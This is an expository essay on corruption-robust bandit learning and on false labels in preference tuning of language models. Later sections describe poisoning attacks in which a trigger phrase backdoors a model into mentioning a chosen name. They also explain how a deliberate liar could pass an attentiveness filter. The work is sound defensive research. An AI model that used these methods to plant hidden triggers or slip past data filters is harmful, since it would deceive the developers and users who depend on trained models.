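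An attacker has to falsify a substantial share of a period's feedback to mislead this learner. Lies totalling 100 in a period of 1,000 rounds can shift an arm's estimate by about 0.2, so an arm that is 0.2 worse than the best may look just as good. If the learner then used that arm throughout the next period, say 4,000 rounds, it would lose 800, or eight times the total of the lies. Most of the effect would have worn off by the period after that. Later lies have to cover a longer period, so they do no more damage relative to their size.

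The factor K comes from attacks that make every arm look equally good. The learner then tries them all equally often, and the next period becomes up to K times as long. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner that does not know C can avoid this factor.

No learner can avoid a loss of order C. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker swaps the two reported rewards with probability ½. The arms look identical in those rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C on average.

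### What 2 per cent of liars can do

Suppose a platform collects one rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from each of 10,000 users, and 2 per cent of them reverse their honest ratings. Each reversal changes a reward by at most 1, so the total corruption C is at most 200. With two options and the constants set to 1, the corruption term in Gupta and colleagues' bound is 400, or 0.04 per rating. When the gap is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the corresponding term for the layered algorithm is over 600,000, but a learner that always chose the worse option would lose only 1,000.

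With two arms and δ = 0.05, BARBAR as published tries both arms equally often during its first period, which lasts about 17,000 rounds. After 10,000 ratings, it would still be choosing at random. A practical version would need smaller constants than the proof uses.

If the share of liars stays at 2 per cent, C grows in proportion to T. With a million ratings, C can be 20,000 and the corruption term 40,000, which is still 0.04 per rating, so collecting more data no longer reduces the guaranteed average loss. If each rating is false independently with the same probability, Gupta and colleagues remove the factor K. This halves the figure to 0.02 per rating, which still does not shrink as T grows.

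The guarantee overstates the harm from liars who are spread evenly among the users. If 2 per cent of users always rate A down and B up, A's apparent rate is 0.588 and B's is 0.51, so even an ordinary learner will normally settle on A. The two would look equal only if about 9 per cent of users lied this way. Evenly spread liars can therefore hide only small differences between options. Lies do much more harm when an option has few ratings and most of them are false.

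The budget also depends on what reporters know when they decide to lie. A diner knows which restaurant he visited when he writes his review. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 users would lie about A but rate B honestly, and the platform shows A to a tenth of users. Only about 200 ratings are false, but C counts all 2,000 because each would have lied if the platform had shown him A.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, count only the lies people actually tell and let the attacker see the learner's choice before acting. When the learner does not know C, they obtain regret of order √(K·T) + K·C² with one type of algorithm and K·C·√T with another. Ignoring constants, with two options (K), 10,000 rounds (T) and 200 false ratings (C), both bounds exceed 10,000, the most the learner could lose on any problem. The first bound is below that maximum only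 when C is below about 70.

### Why inflated ratings do less harm

Ordinary algorithms cope much better if liars can only promote their own products. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019, published 2020), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study sellers who want the learner to choose them as often as possible. Each seller can change only its own rewards, for example by giving discounts to win better ratings, and has a limited budget for doing so. If the budgets total B, the regret of upper-confidence-bound rules, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling is at most of order

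max(B, K·log T).

So the loss grows in proportion to the manipulation, whereas in Jun and colleagues' attack, manipulation of order log T causes a loss of order T.

As with the discounted restaurant meals, an inflated rating leads to more tries, and the honest ratings from those tries dilute it. Suppose B's owner turns 37 thumbs-down into thumbs-up. Over n tries, this raises B's average by 37/n, which is less than the true gap of 0.1 between A and B once n passes 370. Over 10,000 rounds, regret rises from about 88 to about 132. The attacker who used 37 false ratings to lower A's average raised regret to 994.

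When the learner uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, a seller's best strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner chooses it, whatever the other sellers do. Feng and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is then still of order max(B, K·log T), so assuming that sellers are rational does not improve the guarantee.

The sellers' motives matter less than which rewards they can change, since the same bound holds for a single saboteur who controls all the other arms, as long as he cannot lower the best arm's rewards. This suggests that a review site should check bad reviews more carefully than good ones, although that would also make honest complaints harder to post. The site would still need enough honest users to rate the promoted product after the seller's budget ran out.

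### False labels in preference tuning

Researchers have proved similar guarantees for training on preferences. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues that identifies outliers by modeling the noise in the labels. The reward it estimates provably converges to the true one. But a label can be identified as an outlier only by comparison with other labels on similar questions, so this kind of filtering would probably miss votes for an invented animal that nobody else has rated, as in Hillel and colleagues' attack that used only votes.

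Other guarantees allow an error that depends on the share of false data, as in the bandit problem. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) trains several agents at once on fixed preference data. One of its results limits how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy. The limit is on the order of the square root of the share of false data, so halving it would require reducing that share to a quarter of its size.

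Experiments are less encouraging than the theorems. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 language models on preference pairs of which 3 or 5 per cent were false. The attacker could edit the training data directly, as in *Best-of-Venom*, and wanted the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain phrase.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In attacks meant to make the model mention a chosen name, average success against the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 per cent for the smallest model to 78 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model, then fell to 54 per cent for the largest. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant.

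Fu and colleagues also varied the false share r. For Llama-3-8B, the frequency with which the model mentioned Tesla fitted the formula

e^(143.37r − 7.41).

This gives 0.06 per cent with no false pairs, 0.25 per cent when r is 1 per cent, and 4.5 per cent when r is 3 per cent. They conclude that even a small amount of false data can change a model dramatically. For this model and this name, the formula suggests that small amounts have little effect, but that the effect rises steeply as the amount grows.

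They compared several training methods on Llama-2-7B, including rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. The figures below show how many points the model's scores fell on prompts containing the phrase.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 |

On average, rDPO did slightly better than plain DPO, though it was more vulnerable than IPO, another variant. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable despite being designed to correct for noise, but the more cautious conclusion is that the correction hardly helped. IPO's advantage is also uncertain, because its helpfulness score on ordinary prompts differed from that of a model trained on clean data by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

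Methods for noisy labels typically assume that mistakes are random, so they can amplify the effect of a deliberate lie. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and one label in ten is reversed by accident. A then gets 74 per cent of the labels, and a learner given the error rate can recover the true figure as (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80 per cent. If an attacker instead reverses every label on one subject, B gets 80 per cent of the labels on that subject. The same correction raises this to (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 87.5 per cent, which makes the false preference look stronger.

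### Estimating who is paying attention

A developer can also judge users by their whole voting record. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user pairs of answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users will choose at random. If an attentive user prefers the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

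½ + η(μ − ½).

The developer doesn't need to know which answer is better in any particular pair. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 about 27 times. Cai and Li use expectation–maximization to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then estimate each user's level and remove the votes of the users with the lowest estimates.

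The experiments simulated 400 users who each compared 50 pairs of answers. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering gave no improvement, because attentive and careless users then choose at the same rate.

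The method is designed to detect careless users, but a deliberate liar can look attentive. Suppose μ is 0.98, as it was for one pair of models in the tests, and an attacker votes honestly on 40 pairs of answers and votes for the answer containing a false claim on the other 10. If the stronger model wrote the false answer in half of those 10, the attacker chooses that model about 44 times in 50, which gives an estimated attentiveness of 0.8. That would rank him above more than half the users in one of Cai and Li's simulated populations, so the filter would keep all his false votes.

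The filter could also remove honest users. Its simplest form assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a specialist whose questions the weaker model answers better would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts, which would help if the developer had enough votes in each group.

Neither these simulated users nor Fu and colleagues' false pairs changed in response to the defence. In the Chatbot Arena simulations, attackers who mixed in some normal votes mostly escaped detection, and a chatbot user could do the same. If each person's influence is limited, as it is with the strategyproof median, the developer doesn't need to identify liars, but this works only if the developer can tell when several accounts belong to one person.
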